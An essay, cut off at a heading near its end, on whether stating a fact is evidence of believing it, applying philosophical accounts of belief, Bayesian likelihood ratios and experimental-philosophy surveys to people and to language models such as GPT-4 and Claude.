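# Does stating a fact show that you believe it?

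## The Paris example and what counts as believing

In the philosophy of mind, to believe something is to take it to be the case. What a person believes is a proposition, the true or false claim that a sentence expresses. Different sentences can express the same proposition, as "Paris is the capital of France" and "La capitale de la France est Paris" do. People mostly learn what others believe from what they say, so stating a fact is ordinarily evidence of believing it, though a liar can state what he thinks is false and a child can recite a lesson without understanding it. The problem now also arises with language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text to continue text and are usually then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Nearly any of them will name Paris when asked for the capital of France. Philosophers disagree about whether a model believes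 anything when it gives this answer, partly because they disagree about what belief is.

In a November 2023 blog post, *How We Will Decide that Large Language Models Have Beliefs*, Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, compared two kinds of answer from GPT-4, a model made by OpenAI. When he suggested that Nice was the capital of France, GPT-4 contradicted him. It also suggested places other than Paris for a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital, which it could do properly only by relying on the fact that Paris is the capital. In the second answer, that fact served as background knowledge, meaning a fact that the question does not mention but the speaker relies on to reach another conclusion.

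The other answer, about chemistry, appeared in full a day earlier in Schwitzgebel's *Large Language Models are Interestingly Bad with the Periodic Table* (2023). Asked which element is two places to the right of manganese, GPT-4 named iron. The correct answer is cobalt, element 27. GPT-4 then gave manganese the atomic number 25 and iron 26, which puts iron one place to the right, but went on to name technetium, element 43, as manganese's immediate neighbour. This was the first question Schwitzgebel tried, so he had not searched for a bad result. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, found the correct column but put both iron and cobalt in it. Schwitzgebel asked each system three questions about the table and counted two correct answers, both from GPT-4.

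GPT-4 gave the right atomic numbers for manganese and iron. On their own, those two statements were as good as the one about Paris, but the next sentence of the same answer contradicted them.

### From a sentence to a belief

Several steps separate stating a fact from believing it, and the first is producing the sentence. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), a language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next in a text. The program picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The main phase of training rewards the model for predicting text well and does not directly reward it for representing what is true, although later phases add other rewards. After "The capital of France is", a model trained on a great deal of human writing assigns "Paris" a very high probability.

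An assertion puts a proposition forward as true, which an actor speaking a line does not do. It is debatable whether a model's output is ever an assertion. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) avoids this question by using a weaker term, "endorsement", for output that presents a proposition as true, regardless of what underlies it.

Speakers make a sincere assertion when they say what they take themselves to believe, but they may still not fully believe it. The essay *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* describes visitors on a glass bridge over the Grand Canyon who know how strong the glass is, say sincerely that it will hold them, and tremble until they are off it. People can also feel sincere agreement with a sentence they do not understand. Sincerity is hard even to define for a language model, because it depends on whether speakers say what they take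 to be true, and it is unclear whether a model takes anything to be true.

### Three accounts of belief

Whether stating a fact shows belief depends on what belief is. On the dispositional account, to believe a proposition is to have a certain pattern of dispositions, which are tendencies to act, infer or feel in particular ways under particular conditions. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) develops this idea using the belief that there is beer in the fridge, and sorts the relevant dispositions into behavioural, cognitive and phenomenal ones, the last of which concern conscious experience. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France has dispositions of all three kinds. She will say so if asked, and will go to Paris if she wants to see the French parliament (behavioural). If she hears that a friend has moved to the French capital, she will conclude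 that he lives in Paris (cognitive). She will feel surprise if a headline places the capital in Lyon (phenomenal).

Nobody could write out the full list, and no item on it is essential. The account resembles how we ordinarily understand character traits. A hot-tempered man flares up at small provocations, cools slowly, and so on, and no further fact about him makes him hot-tempered. Similarly, "believes" describes someone better the more of the pattern he fits and the more central those parts are. People who fit only some of it are in-between cases, and neither "believes" nor "does not believe" quite describes them.

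The dispositions also hold only when nothing interferes. A quiz contestant who has taken a bribe to lose may answer "Lyon" while still believing the answer is Paris. The bribe excuses his answer, and his other dispositions still fit the belief. If a contestant answers "Lyon" with no bribe, misunderstanding or joke to excuse it, observers have reason to expect that he lacks some of the other dispositions too. On this account, a correct statement displays one of the central dispositions that make up the belief, but it does not guarantee the others and is not strictly required for belief.

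On the representational account, to believe that Paris is the capital of France is to have a mental representation with that content, which plays the right causal role in reasoning and action. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, defend a version in which the representations are structured rather like sentences, and psychology's general laws about how people acquire, store and change beliefs determine the right role. They hold that beliefs are literally stored, and remark that the memory that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey looks like one more stored belief. The belief about Paris would be another.

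Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that a person does not store everything she would agree to. Someone who has stored the proposition that there are eight planets can infer that there are fewer than 127, but this takes an extra step, so she should be slower to judge the second claim true, other things being equal. Most adults have presumably stored "Paris is the capital of France", and they infer "Paris is not the capital of Peru" when asked. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also think that a person may store inconsistent beliefs separately, so that one influences what she says while another influences her less deliberate behaviour.

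For a representationalist, therefore, stating that Paris is the capital is an effect of the belief, not part of it. The statement is good evidence that the speaker has some representation of Paris as the capital that is available to speech. It doesn't show whether the speaker had already stored that representation or had just inferred it, or whether anything besides speech uses it. Silence is even weaker evidence that someone lacks the belief, because people can be temporarily unable to recall something they have stored, as often happens with names.

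According to interpretationism, a view associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has the beliefs that an observer would attribute to it under the best interpretation of its behaviour in its surroundings. The best interpretation is roughly the one that predicts what the system does by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett calls this way of predicting the intentional stance, and contrasts it with prediction from physical laws and prediction from what a thing was built to do. The online survey *Agents and Philosophy* gives a model's "belief" about Paris as an example of the intentional stance.

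A single statement gives an interpreter little reason to attribute a belief. If we only needed to predict that a program will answer "Paris" when asked for the French capital, we could describe it as completing familiar sentences, and talk of belief would add nothing. Attributing a belief starts to be useful when it predicts many different things, such as the program's answer, its travel advice and its correction of the remark about Nice. Smolin and Wilder (2026) test this empirically in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* and report that inferred beliefs are useful for predicting the outputs of highly capable models. Goldstein and Levinstein are more hesitant. They find strong evidence that models represent the world, but consider it unsettled whether models have the stable dispositions to act that belief and desire require.

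### Is the dispositional account unscientific?

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum raise the sharpest objection to the dispositional account. They argue that it only describes the dispositions that a science of belief should explain. One of their examples is an old card-sorting experiment. People told to pick out the spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although both instructions select the same cards. If believing that one has a particular task involves a representation with parts, that would explain the difference, because the second group's representation contains negations, which take time to process. A dispositionalist can report that the second group tends to be slower, but has to look outside the account for the reason.

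They make a similar point about inference. Believing that the embassy is in the capital and that the capital is Paris causes someone to believe that the embassy is in Paris. In their view, causes of this kind must be particular states that interact with one another, and a tendency is not such a state. If the dispositionalist answers that representations underlie the tendencies and do the causing, then representations explain the behaviour that belief was meant to explain, and there seems little reason to identify belief with anything else.

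In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* (*Studia Semiotyczne*), Schwitzgebel replies that research on what underlies belief is welcome but produces a science of human belief, or perhaps of mammalian belief. He argues that an account meant to cover aliens or future machines should not depend on how human brains happen to work. He points out that nobody calls personality psychology unscientific for describing extraversion by what extraverts do and feel. He adds that people care about one another's beliefs because they care how others will act, feel and reason, and that they care about cognitive architecture only so far as it supports those things. In an earlier post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), he says that cognitive science is still too unsettled to establish what form the representations take, but that he will give up dispositionalism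 if it ever identifies the one structure that people have when they believe something.

In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel (2023) also counters that representationalism raises questions with no sensible answer, such as which stored content about the beer in the fridge got a person out of her chair, when she might have stored many nearly identical ones.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum anticipated the comparison with personality. They concede that knowing someone is conscientious helps to predict that he will keep his sink clear of dishes, but say it does not describe the mechanism that makes him wash them. That seems right, and it narrows the disagreement. The card experiment is good evidence that people represent their tasks in structured ways, but it does not settle whether "belief" should name the structure or the pattern that the structure produces. The choice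 matters less for judging a particular speaker than the dispute suggests, because a representationalist too must usually infer what is stored from what the speaker says and does. The accounts differ in two cases: when an investigator can examine the speaker's internal workings, as with a language model, and when the speaker may have no conscious experience.

### Belief without the consciousness

Language models pose a problem on Schwitzgebel's own account, because part of the pattern that constitutes belief consists of experiences. Someone who wonders what a friend believes wants to know what the friend would inwardly think and feel, as well as what she would do. Schwitzgebel would therefore count an entity that behaved in every way like a believer but experienced nothing as an in-between case at best, since it would match one large part of the pattern and miss another. He expects no agreement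 for a long time on whether any machine is conscious, so the question of whether a model believes in the full sense may have no usable answer.

Schwitzgebel's solution is a second concept, belief*. A system has a belief* if it shows a belief-like pattern of behaviour and inference, whether or not it is conscious. He predicts that people will soon drop the asterisk in speech and that the ordinary word will come to cover both concepts. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that everyday practice already gives some reason, though one that could be overridden, to ascribe beliefs and knowledge to language models, provided that those states are understood as requiring little metaphysically. It urges more caution about consciousness. This position differs little from Schwitzgebel's in practice, but his asterisk stops a finding about a model's answers from being mistaken for a finding about its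 experience.

The 2023 post gave four conditions for belief*, and the article in *Studia Semiotyczne* revised them and added a fifth. Applied to the Paris example, the conditions are as follows.

1. When someone asks directly, the model consistently outputs the proposition or something with similar content. The answer should be Paris whether the question is "What is the capital of France?", the same question in Portuguese, or "Is Nice the French capital?" A bare statement is a single sample of this behaviour.

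2. The model frequently outputs the proposition, or text consistent with it, when the proposition is relevant to something else that it is writing. The request for a holiday away from the capital belongs here. So does a request for a short history of French government, in which Paris should turn up in the right role without prompting.

3. The model rarely denies the proposition, rarely produces text that would count as an admission of ignorance in a human writer, and rarely denies what plainly follows from the proposition and its other beliefs*. If it believes* that Paris lies on the Seine, it should not deny that the capital of France does.

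4. When the proposition and other things that the model believes* plainly imply some further proposition, and the truth of the text to come depends on that further proposition, the model commonly outputs it or enters a state that makes it easier to output later. Suppose that the model believes* that the Japanese embassy stands in the capital. Someone who asks it to plan a trip to the embassy should get a train to Paris.

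5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless new evidence against the proposition appears. A user's bare insistence on Nice is no evidence worth the name and should change nothing. A credible report that the French government had moved to Lyon should change a good deal, and a model that went on reciting "Paris" regardless would be showing something other than a well-kept belief*.

Such definitions need careful wording, as the third condition shows. The 2023 version was about denying propositions that imply the one in question. But "Paris is the capital of both France and Belgium" implies that Paris is the capital of France, and someone who fully believes that Paris is the capital of France will still deny the claim about both countries. The later version is about denying propositions that follow from the one in question, which does conflict with believing it.

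The conditions use words such as "consistently", "frequently" and "rarely" without giving numbers. Schwitzgebel regards this vagueness as a merit, because terms for human belief and character are vague too, and he advises asking whether an ascription is good enough for the purpose at hand. But the vagueness also means that two careful people can apply the conditions to the same transcript and disagree. The conditions still work well for telling very weak evidence of belief from stronger evidence. A bare statement is directly relevant to the first condition but, taken alone, provides almost no evidence about the other four. The exchange about Nice and the tourist, though short and with only one model, provided evidence about nearly all the conditions.

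### How far language models meet the conditions

In the *Studia Semiotyczne* article, Schwitzgebel concludes that language models do not generally satisfy these conditions, because they make things up, retract what they have said, and draw tangled inferences. This conclusion should be dated, because it rests on his trials of ChatGPT 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the one answer he prints is from 11 March 2025. In that answer, to the manganese question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet first said that the element was iron, reasoning that two places on from number 25 is number 27, "which is iron". It then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and finished by naming cobalt. On other tries it got the answer right, or wrong in other ways. ChatGPT 4.5 similarly wavered over whether waffles are better than eggs. Schwitzgebel was much more favourable about Paris, where he found excellent stability and good use of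 the fact in inference, and he thought it reasonable to say that ChatGPT "knows" the fact.

The cobalt failures do not show that models believe nothing. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call it a fallacy to infer from poor performance that a system has no mental life, and point out that children give bizarre answers and still have plenty of beliefs. They go further and treat a model's ability to answer ordinary questions, such as what the capital of France is, as an observation from which theorising should start. Schwitzgebel infers only that a model that gives iron, technetium and cobalt at different times has no belief* about which element is two to the right of manganese. Similarly, a child who gave three different answers to the same sum would have no belief about that sum, even if she had many other beliefs.

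The representational account brings out a further complication, because hardly anyone has "cobalt is two to the right of manganese" stored as a fact. A chemist works it out from the order of the elements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did eventually produce that order correctly, so it failed more at using the facts than at having them. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) tests this distinction with two tasks. In one, the model must name the element with a given atomic number. In the other, it must name, for instance, the element with one more proton than nitrogen. A model that passes the first task and fails the second can state the facts but doesn't use them as background knowledge, even for a question one step away.

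Newer work broadly supports the idea that simple geography is firmer ground than most, though it tests stability in a different way. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, studied 12 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, none of them among the systems that Schwitzgebel had tried. They trained a classifier on each model's internal activity to sort statements into true, false and neither, and counted a statement as believed when the classifier read it as true. For a believed statement *P* they then took every other statement *x* that the model did not reject, had the model process the sentence "Given *x*, *P*", and estimated the probability of *P* given *x*. The stability of *P* is a simple fraction:

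stability of *P* = (number of *x* for which Pr(*P* given *x*) stays above the threshold for belief) ÷ (number of *x*)

A score of 1 means that nothing else the model accepts, or leaves undecided, dislodges *P*. Statements about which country a city is in had an average stability of 0.88 in the median model, against 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. Confidence, meaning how strongly a model supported a statement on its own, explained less than half of the variation in stability. In 83.3 per cent of the 36 combinations of model and subject, less stable statements shifted more on average under repeated challenge in conversation than more stable statements with equal support.

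These figures are consistent with Schwitzgebel's impression of Paris but don't confirm it. The statements are about where cities are, not which of them are capitals, and the scores depend on a classifier applied to a model's internal activity, which may make mistakes on sentences as odd as "Given that Oslo is in Norway, Paris is in France". A score of 0.88 also means that about one in eight of the other statements was enough to push a typical belief about a city below the threshold, which is a lot for facts of this kind. Models can be unstable about capitals too, since Sokol and colleagues persuaded some models from late 2025 to accept Barcelona as the capital of Spain.

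Schwitzgebel's manganese question would be easy to repeat on current models, but a correct answer would show little by itself. The test of belief* would be whether the model still produced cobalt when the user reversed the question, when the user suggested nickel, and when another chemistry problem depended on the answer without naming it.

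## How much a correct statement counts as evidence of belief

Evidence supports a hypothesis when it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Dividing the first of these probabilities by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' theorem turns that ratio into a rule for revising an opinion. The rule uses odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

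posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of a hypothesis before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. Here the hypothesis is that a speaker believes Paris is the capital of France, and the evidence is that she says it is when asked. Nearly everyone who believes this would say it, so the strength of the evidence depends mostly on how often someone who didn't believe it would say the same thing.

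Suppose a class has drilled a list of capitals for a test. Pupils who believe that Paris is the capital of France answer correctly 98 per cent of the time, and pupils who have only memorised the words answer correctly 90 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.09. If a teacher thinks a pupil is equally likely to be in either group, a correct answer should raise the teacher's estimate that the pupil is a believer from 50 per cent to only about 52 per cent.

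Suppose the teacher then asks where a visitor should go to see the French parliament, and that believers get this right 90 per cent of the time and memorisers 20 per cent (invented figures again). The ratio is 4.5, which alone would raise a 50 per cent probability of belief to 82 per cent. Multiplying this by the ratio for the direct answer gives 4.9, which raises the probability to about 83 per cent, so the direct answer adds about one percentage point.

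Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two results are independent both among pupils who believe the fact and among those who don't. For instance, memorisers who get one question right must be no more likely than other memorisers to get the second right. Asking the direct question ten times breaks this condition. Ten ratios of 1.09 multiply to about 2.3, which would raise the teacher's estimate to 70 per cent. But a memoriser who has said "Paris" once will almost certainly say it the next nine times, so the repetition should hardly change her estimate. An indirect question also breaks the condition if it was on the drill sheet.

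The ratio is so low because the whole class has drilled the list. If only one in ten of the non-believing pupils had learned it, and the rest guessed "Paris" 5 per cent of the time, non-believers as a group would answer correctly 13.5 per cent of the time. The ratio would then be about 7.3, and the same answer would raise the teacher's confidence that the pupil believes it from 50 to 88 per cent. A statement can also be strong evidence of belief when few believers would make it. If one in ten drivers who believe that a bridge is closed would mention it to a stranger, and one in a thousand drivers who don't believe it would, the ratio is 100. People seldom have a motive to volunteer things they don't believe, so taking them at their word is usually sound.

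High prior odds can also make the Paris statement seem like stronger evidence than it is. When a French adult says that Paris is the capital of France, a listener can be confident that she believes it, but could have been almost as confident before she spoke.

### When a wrong answer is stronger evidence

In the drilled class, a wrong answer is much stronger evidence than a right one. Believers give a wrong answer 2 per cent of the time and memorisers 10 per cent, a likelihood ratio of 0.2. If the teacher starts out thinking a student is equally likely to be either, a wrong answer lowers the estimated chance that the student is a believer from 50 to 17 per cent, while a right answer raises it only to 52 per cent.

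This imbalance follows from the rule. If the teacher could expect, on average, to end up more confident than she started, she ought to be more confident already. The likely small rise must therefore balance the unlikely large fall. She has a 94 per cent chance of hearing a right answer, which raises her confidence by 2 points, and a 6 per cent chance of hearing a wrong one, which lowers it by 33, so the expected gain and loss cancel out.

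A failure is strong evidence only when believers rarely fail. If nerves made believers fail 8 per cent of the time instead of 2, while memorisers failed as often as before, a failure would lower the teacher's confidence that the pupil has the belief only to 44 per cent. So when a flustered pupil says nothing, that is weak evidence that she lacks the belief, but when a calm and serious pupil answers "Lyon", that is strong evidence. GPT-4's answer about manganese counted strongly against it because a student who knew the order of the elements well would almost never put technetium next to manganese.

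### Other explanations of a correct statement

Each way of giving the right answer without believing it makes non-believers more likely to give it. The simplest way is recitation, since a child can learn the sentence about Paris as she might learn a song in a foreign language. A person can also still be able to say a sentence after forgetting what it means, as seems to have happened to Mrs. T, an old woman with severe memory loss whom the philosopher Stephen Stich described.

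Students earn marks in an exam by giving the answer on the syllabus, so a student who thinks the syllabus is wrong has the same reason to give that answer as one who agrees with it. A correct answer on a multiple-choice exam may also be a guess, since someone who picks at random from five options will be right a fifth of the time.

Pretence weakens the evidence further. An actor whose script contains the line will say it whatever he thinks about France, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and his performance doesn't change the odds that he believes it. Role-play by a language model raises the same difficulty.

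Jennifer Lackey, a philosopher at Northwestern University, gives the example of Stella, a fourth-grade teacher and devout Christian who believes in creationism on faith. Stella recognises the scientific evidence is against it, and she thinks teachers should tell pupils what the evidence supports. She therefore tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She is not acting a part, but she does not believe what she says. Lackey calls this a selfless assertion and considers it entirely proper.

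Stella's pupils can learn something true about human origins from her, but her statement doesn't show them what she believes, because a teacher who accepted evolution would tell them the same thing. This holds even if, as a critic might object, Stella is speaking for the curriculum and not asserting anything herself, since her pupils would hear the same sentence either way. What she says to friends at church would be better evidence of her beliefs, because her job gives her no reason to defend evolution there.

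A language model may state a fact correctly because of how it produces text, rather than because it believes the fact. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London proposed this explanation in 2022, and van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) illustrate it in *Large Language Models* with the Dutch capital. According to Shanahan, someone who prompts a model with "The capital city of the Netherlands is" is really asking which word most probably comes next, given the statistical patterns in the model's training data. The likely answer is "Amsterdam". On this view, a correct answer gives us no reason to speak of the model's knowledge of geography, or to compare its grasp of the question with a person's.

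Van Dijk and colleagues accept that models learn by predicting words, but reply that a model can become good at prediction by developing ways of representing its input that it wasn't explicitly trained to have. Studies of models' internal activity have found that they group words into phrases, so a model could treat "of the Netherlands" as information about "the capital city". Models also represent words as lists of numbers that capture relations of meaning matching human judgements, and van Dijk and colleagues think "the Netherlands" and "Amsterdam" are probably related in this way. They do not claim that a model necessarily uses these representations to find the answer, or that it really understands the question.

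Shanahan's description fits everything a model writes, including any answer that draws on a well-organised store of geographical information, so it does not show that a model lacks belief*. It does show that "Amsterdam" was a likely output with or without such a store, so the likelihood ratio is near 1. The reply doesn't raise the ratio much, because a model that only associated the two names could also represent them as related. It would be stronger evidence if the same internal information also guided the model's travel advice and its corrections of other people's mistakes.

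Van Dijk and colleagues also recommend testing a model on the same item several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and rewording the item. They do so because one output is a poor estimate of what a model can do. Such trials could replace the invented 98 per cent with a measured rate. The 90 per cent is harder to replace, because measuring it would require a model that the investigator already knew had only memorised the words.

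### Knowledge without belief

A speaker may also have properly learned a fact without clearly believing it, although most epistemologists deny that this can happen. On the standard analysis, someone knows a proposition only if it is true, she believes it and she is justified in believing it. The claim that knowledge requires belief is called the entailment thesis. If it is correct, a statement that shows knowledge also shows belief.

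Colin Radford challenged the thesis that knowledge requires belief in 1966 with the example of a student called Jean, which Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011) retell in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*. Jean is quite certain that he knows no English history. When someone asks him for dates, such as the year Queen Elizabeth died, he gets many right, although he feels he is guessing. The results surprise him, and he concludes that he did know some history after all. Radford thought Jean had known that Elizabeth died in 1603 without believing it. David Armstrong replied that the case was too unclear to test a philosophical analysis, and that philosophers should first build a theory on firmer evidence. Radford answered that perhaps the case was clear, and that philosophers had trained their intuitions on too narrow a range of examples.

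Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel took the question to people passing by on the campus of the University of Wisconsin at Madison, offering a candy bar for a completed questionnaire. They wrote five stories:

- Kate has learned the date of Elizabeth's death and recited it to a friend a few hours before her exam. The teacher announces that one minute remains, Kate panics, nothing comes to her, and she writes "1603" as a guess.
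- Ben has read that a bridge on his way to work is closed and has planned another route. The next morning, absorbed in his music, he drives past the turning and on towards the bridge.
- Juliet, a professor, openly affirms that student athletes are as capable as other students, and has good evidence for it, but habitually treats them as less intelligent.
- Jamie has just watched an unrealistic horror film in which aliens hatch in taps. She shouts "Don't do it!" when her friend goes to pour a glass of water.
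- Tim vehemently denies that his wife is having an affair, despite two years of clues and a confession that she took back. He grows anxious when she is late and keeps picturing her with another man.

Each participant read one story and answered one question, either whether the character knew the proposition or whether the character believed it. Thirty people answered each version.

| Character and proposition | Said "knows" | Said "believes" |
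|---|---|---|
| Kate: Elizabeth died in 1603 | 87% | 37% |
| Ben: the bridge is closed | 67% | 50% |
| Juliet: the athletes are as capable | 63% | 23% |
| Jamie: only water will come out | 83% | 30% |
| Tim: his wife is cheating | 87% | 67% |
| All five stories | 77% | 41% |

The differences for Kate, Juliet and Jamie were each statistically significant. The control stories make some simple explanations unlikely. Participants readily said that a man who watches a tree fall in his yard both knows and believes that it fell, so they were not avoiding "believes" merely because "knows" was also true. When Kate wrote the wrong date, 1613, 27 per cent said that she believed it, close to the 37 per cent for the right date. Replacing "believe" with "think" made little difference for Ben, Juliet and Jamie, but it raised agreement for Kate to 77 per cent, possibly because some people took "think" to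 mean "suspect". Of another 40 people asked about the question in the abstract, 21 said that someone can know something without believing it.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel wanted to show that the entailment thesis is not obvious enough to accept without an argument, and their results seem sufficient for that. They do not claim that majority opinion can settle what knowledge is.

### Did Kate believe it all along?

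Each person in that experiment answered only one question, so nobody said that Kate both knew the date and did not believe it. Rose and Schaffer repeated the studies in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief* (2013), and *Belief through Thick and Thin* (Buckwalter, Rose and Turri, 2015) summarises the results. When the same people answered both questions, more than half said that Kate knew the date but did not believe it.

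Rose and Schaffer still think Kate believes that Elizabeth died in 1603. They distinguish occurrent belief, a thought someone is consciously endorsing, from dispositional belief, which is information available in the mind for endorsement. Adults still believe that 7 + 5 = 12 while they are asleep, so knowledge can require only dispositional belief. Kate stored the date when she studied, and she presumably didn't write the right one by accident. On their view, her panic masks her disposition to recall it, just as careful packing can stop a fragile glass from shattering when something hits it.

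They therefore asked people whether Kate still believed the date in the sense that she held it in her mind, even if she could not access it. When asked questions of this kind, about 60 per cent said that she both knew and believed the date, and roughly 70 per cent of those who said she knew it also said she believed it. This result is limited evidence, because the question includes a definition of belief that Kate plainly meets. People can apply that definition when given it, but it may not be what they ordinarily mean by "believe".

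Rose and Schaffer's dispositional belief requires much less than Schwitzgebel's dispositional account, which looks for a broad pattern of dispositions. Juliet has the information about her athletes available and readily endorses it, but she lacks much of the rest of the pattern. Kate is a less convincing example of missing belief, because her panic is the kind of interference that Schwitzgebel excuses. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel themselves say that whatever tendency she lacks may be missing only briefly.

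### The dog and the geocentrist

Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2013), in *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)*, looked for cases in which nothing like panic keeps the character from accessing the information. Their four studies used characters including a cash register, a border collie and God. In the dog study, as Buckwalter and colleagues describe it, a collie named Cassie barks four times when asked for 2 + 2 and nine times when asked for 4 + 5. Each participant said whether Cassie knows that 2 + 2 = 4 and whether she believes it, and 28 per cent said that she knows it but does not believe it.

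In the other story, Karen is a first-year university student whose parents taught her at home that the earth is at the centre of the universe. She accepts this and holds that the earth does not revolve around the sun, despite what she has learned in physics class. In the final exam she marks "The earth revolves around the sun" as true and scores 100 per cent. Forty-six per cent of participants said Karen knows that the earth revolves around the sun but does not believe it. Among those who said she knows it, 85 per cent denied that she believes it.

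Karen's exam answer is correct, but the story describes her as holding the opposite view, so it is not surprising that few people took the answer as a sign of belief. It is more surprising that so many said she knew it was true. Buckwalter and colleagues list several possible distortions in these results. For example, the story may suggest a religious sense of "believe", and people may reason that everyone knows the earth goes round the sun.

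### Thin and thick belief

Buckwalter and colleagues propose that "believe" has two ordinary senses. Someone thinly believes a proposition if she represents it as true and stores it as information. Thick belief requires something more, such as liking that the proposition is true, emotionally endorsing it, openly avowing it or acting to promote it. They hold that knowledge requires only thin belief, and that people who deny that Karen believes are thinking of thick belief.

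They tested this on 329 people recruited online in the United States. One group read the original story about Karen. A second group read a version with an added sentence, in which she tells friends that she respects her parents but cannot deny the evidence that the earth revolves around the sun. A third group read the original story but was asked whether Karen thinks "at least on some level" that the earth revolves around the sun. In the first group, 11 per cent said she believed it, compared with 61 per cent in the second and 66 per cent in the third. The share who said she knew it but did not believe it was 37 per cent with the original question and 12 per cent with the "some level" question.

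The same changes had smaller effects in a study of Cassie with 322 people. Without them, 48 per cent agreed that she believed the sum. This rose to 66 per cent when the story had her barking answers to help other dogs, and to 70 per cent with the "some level" question. In a third study, 102 people were asked whether God knows that 2 + 2 = 4 and whether God thinks so on some level. For each question, 61 per cent said yes. Another 100 people read about either Karen or Cassie and answered both belief questions. For Karen, 52 per cent said that she thinks it on some level and 20 per cent that she believes it. For Cassie, the figures were 68 and 46 per cent.

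The added sentence about Karen's friends is weak evidence that "believe" has two senses, because a reader could conclude that she has changed her mind. It is better evidence about how people weigh statements. Nearly everyone was unwilling to say that Karen believed her exam answer, but most of them were willing after reading that she had told her friends the evidence is undeniable. That is sensible, since a geocentrist has a reason to write "true" in an exam and much less reason to say this to her friends.

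Most of the case for thin belief therefore rests on the "some level" question, whose wording could make people more likely to say yes. A follow-up with 64 people supports this suspicion. When the question about knowledge also included "at least on some level", 80 per cent said Karen knew, compared with 47 per cent of the earlier group who answered the plain question. But the phrase does not make people agree to anything. Buckwalter and colleagues told 107 people about Sloan, who has skipped every astronomy class and picks the right value of the gravitational constant at random from five options. Only 28 per cent of those asked the "some level" question said he thinks his answer is the best approximation. In another group, 23 per cent said he believes it, and in a third, 17 per cent said that on some level he knows it.

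Kate and Sloan both gave a correct answer that felt like a guess. A large majority of people said Kate knew the answer and very few said Sloan did, but only a minority said that either of them believed it. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and somewhat different questions. People seem to care a great deal about where an answer came from when they judge knowledge, and less when they judge belief.

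### Which explanation fits the cases

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel explain their results with Gilbert Ryle's idea that knowing is a capacity to get things right, while believing is a tendency. Someone can know how to juggle six balls and still drop them on most attempts. Similarly, Juliet can act on what she has learned about her athletes but mostly does not. On this view, all five characters clearly know, and most are in-between cases of belief.

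Murray and colleagues argue that this does not explain their own results, and Cassie does seem to be a problem for it. In the story, she has a reliable tendency to bark the right number, yet a fair number of people still didn't say she believed the answer. Murray and colleagues propose instead that belief, unlike knowledge, requires mental assent, perhaps a feeling of conviction. That accounts for the responses to Karen, and also to Cassie, since people may doubt that a dog assents to arithmetic.

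The conviction account fits the cases of Juliet and Tim less well. Juliet openly affirms that her athletes are as capable as anyone, but only 23 per cent of people said that she believes it. Tim rejects the idea that his wife is cheating, but 67 per cent said that he believes she is. If people attributed belief according to assent, these figures should be roughly reversed. Rose and Schaffer discount Juliet's case because moral disapproval can affect what people say about a character's mind, and Buckwalter and colleagues set it aside for a similar reason. Disapproval may explain some of Juliet's low score, but not why so many people attributed to Tim a belief that he denies.

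Thick belief can accommodate all these cases, but partly because Buckwalter and colleagues allow so many ways for a belief to be thick. They open with Michael, a politician who has praised help for the poor in his speeches but does nothing when a vote on aid comes up. Avowing the importance of aid and acting on it are both ways of thickening a belief, and Michael has done only the first, so the label doesn't settle whether he has the thick belief. The dispositional account is more informative because it says which parts of the pattern he has and which he lacks.

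Buckwalter and colleagues also defend the link between knowledge and thin belief by pointing out that a listener can challenge an assertion with "You don't know that", "That isn't true" or "You don't believe that". They explain these challenges by supposing that only knowledge entitles a person to assert something, and that knowledge requires true belief. Lackey's teacher, Stella, is a difficulty for this argument, because "You don't believe that" would be true if said to her, yet she would still seem entitled to teach the lesson.

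The likelihood ratio depends on which of these senses of belief we use. Suppose a student with no information about Elizabeth would write "1603" 1 per cent of the time, and a student who had stored the date would write it 90 per cent of the time (again, invented figures). The ratio is 90, so the answer is excellent evidence of thin belief. It is weaker evidence of belief*, which, like Schwitzgebel's full notion of belief, requires a broader and steadier pattern. Many students who lack that pattern have still stored the date, and they will write "1603" nearly as often as students who have it.

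## Checking that the speaker understands the statement

Mrs. T, the old woman who could still say a sentence after forgetting what it meant, had worked for Stephen Stich's family when he was a child. Stich (1983) tells her story in a somewhat idealised form in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*.

The assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked Mrs. T, a young woman who followed politics closely. In her sixties she still often told the story and explained how it had affected politics at the time. In her seventies her memory began to fail, although her reasoning still seemed sharp. She forgot where she had left her knitting, then how the Senate differed from the House, then what a president did. A few weeks before her death, she could still answer that McKinley had been assassinated, but she could not say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination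 was, or what dying was. She did not know whether she herself had died.

Stich asked people whether Mrs. T still believed at that point that McKinley was assassinated. Nearly all of them said that she clearly didn't.

### Why Mrs. T is a problem for some theories of belief

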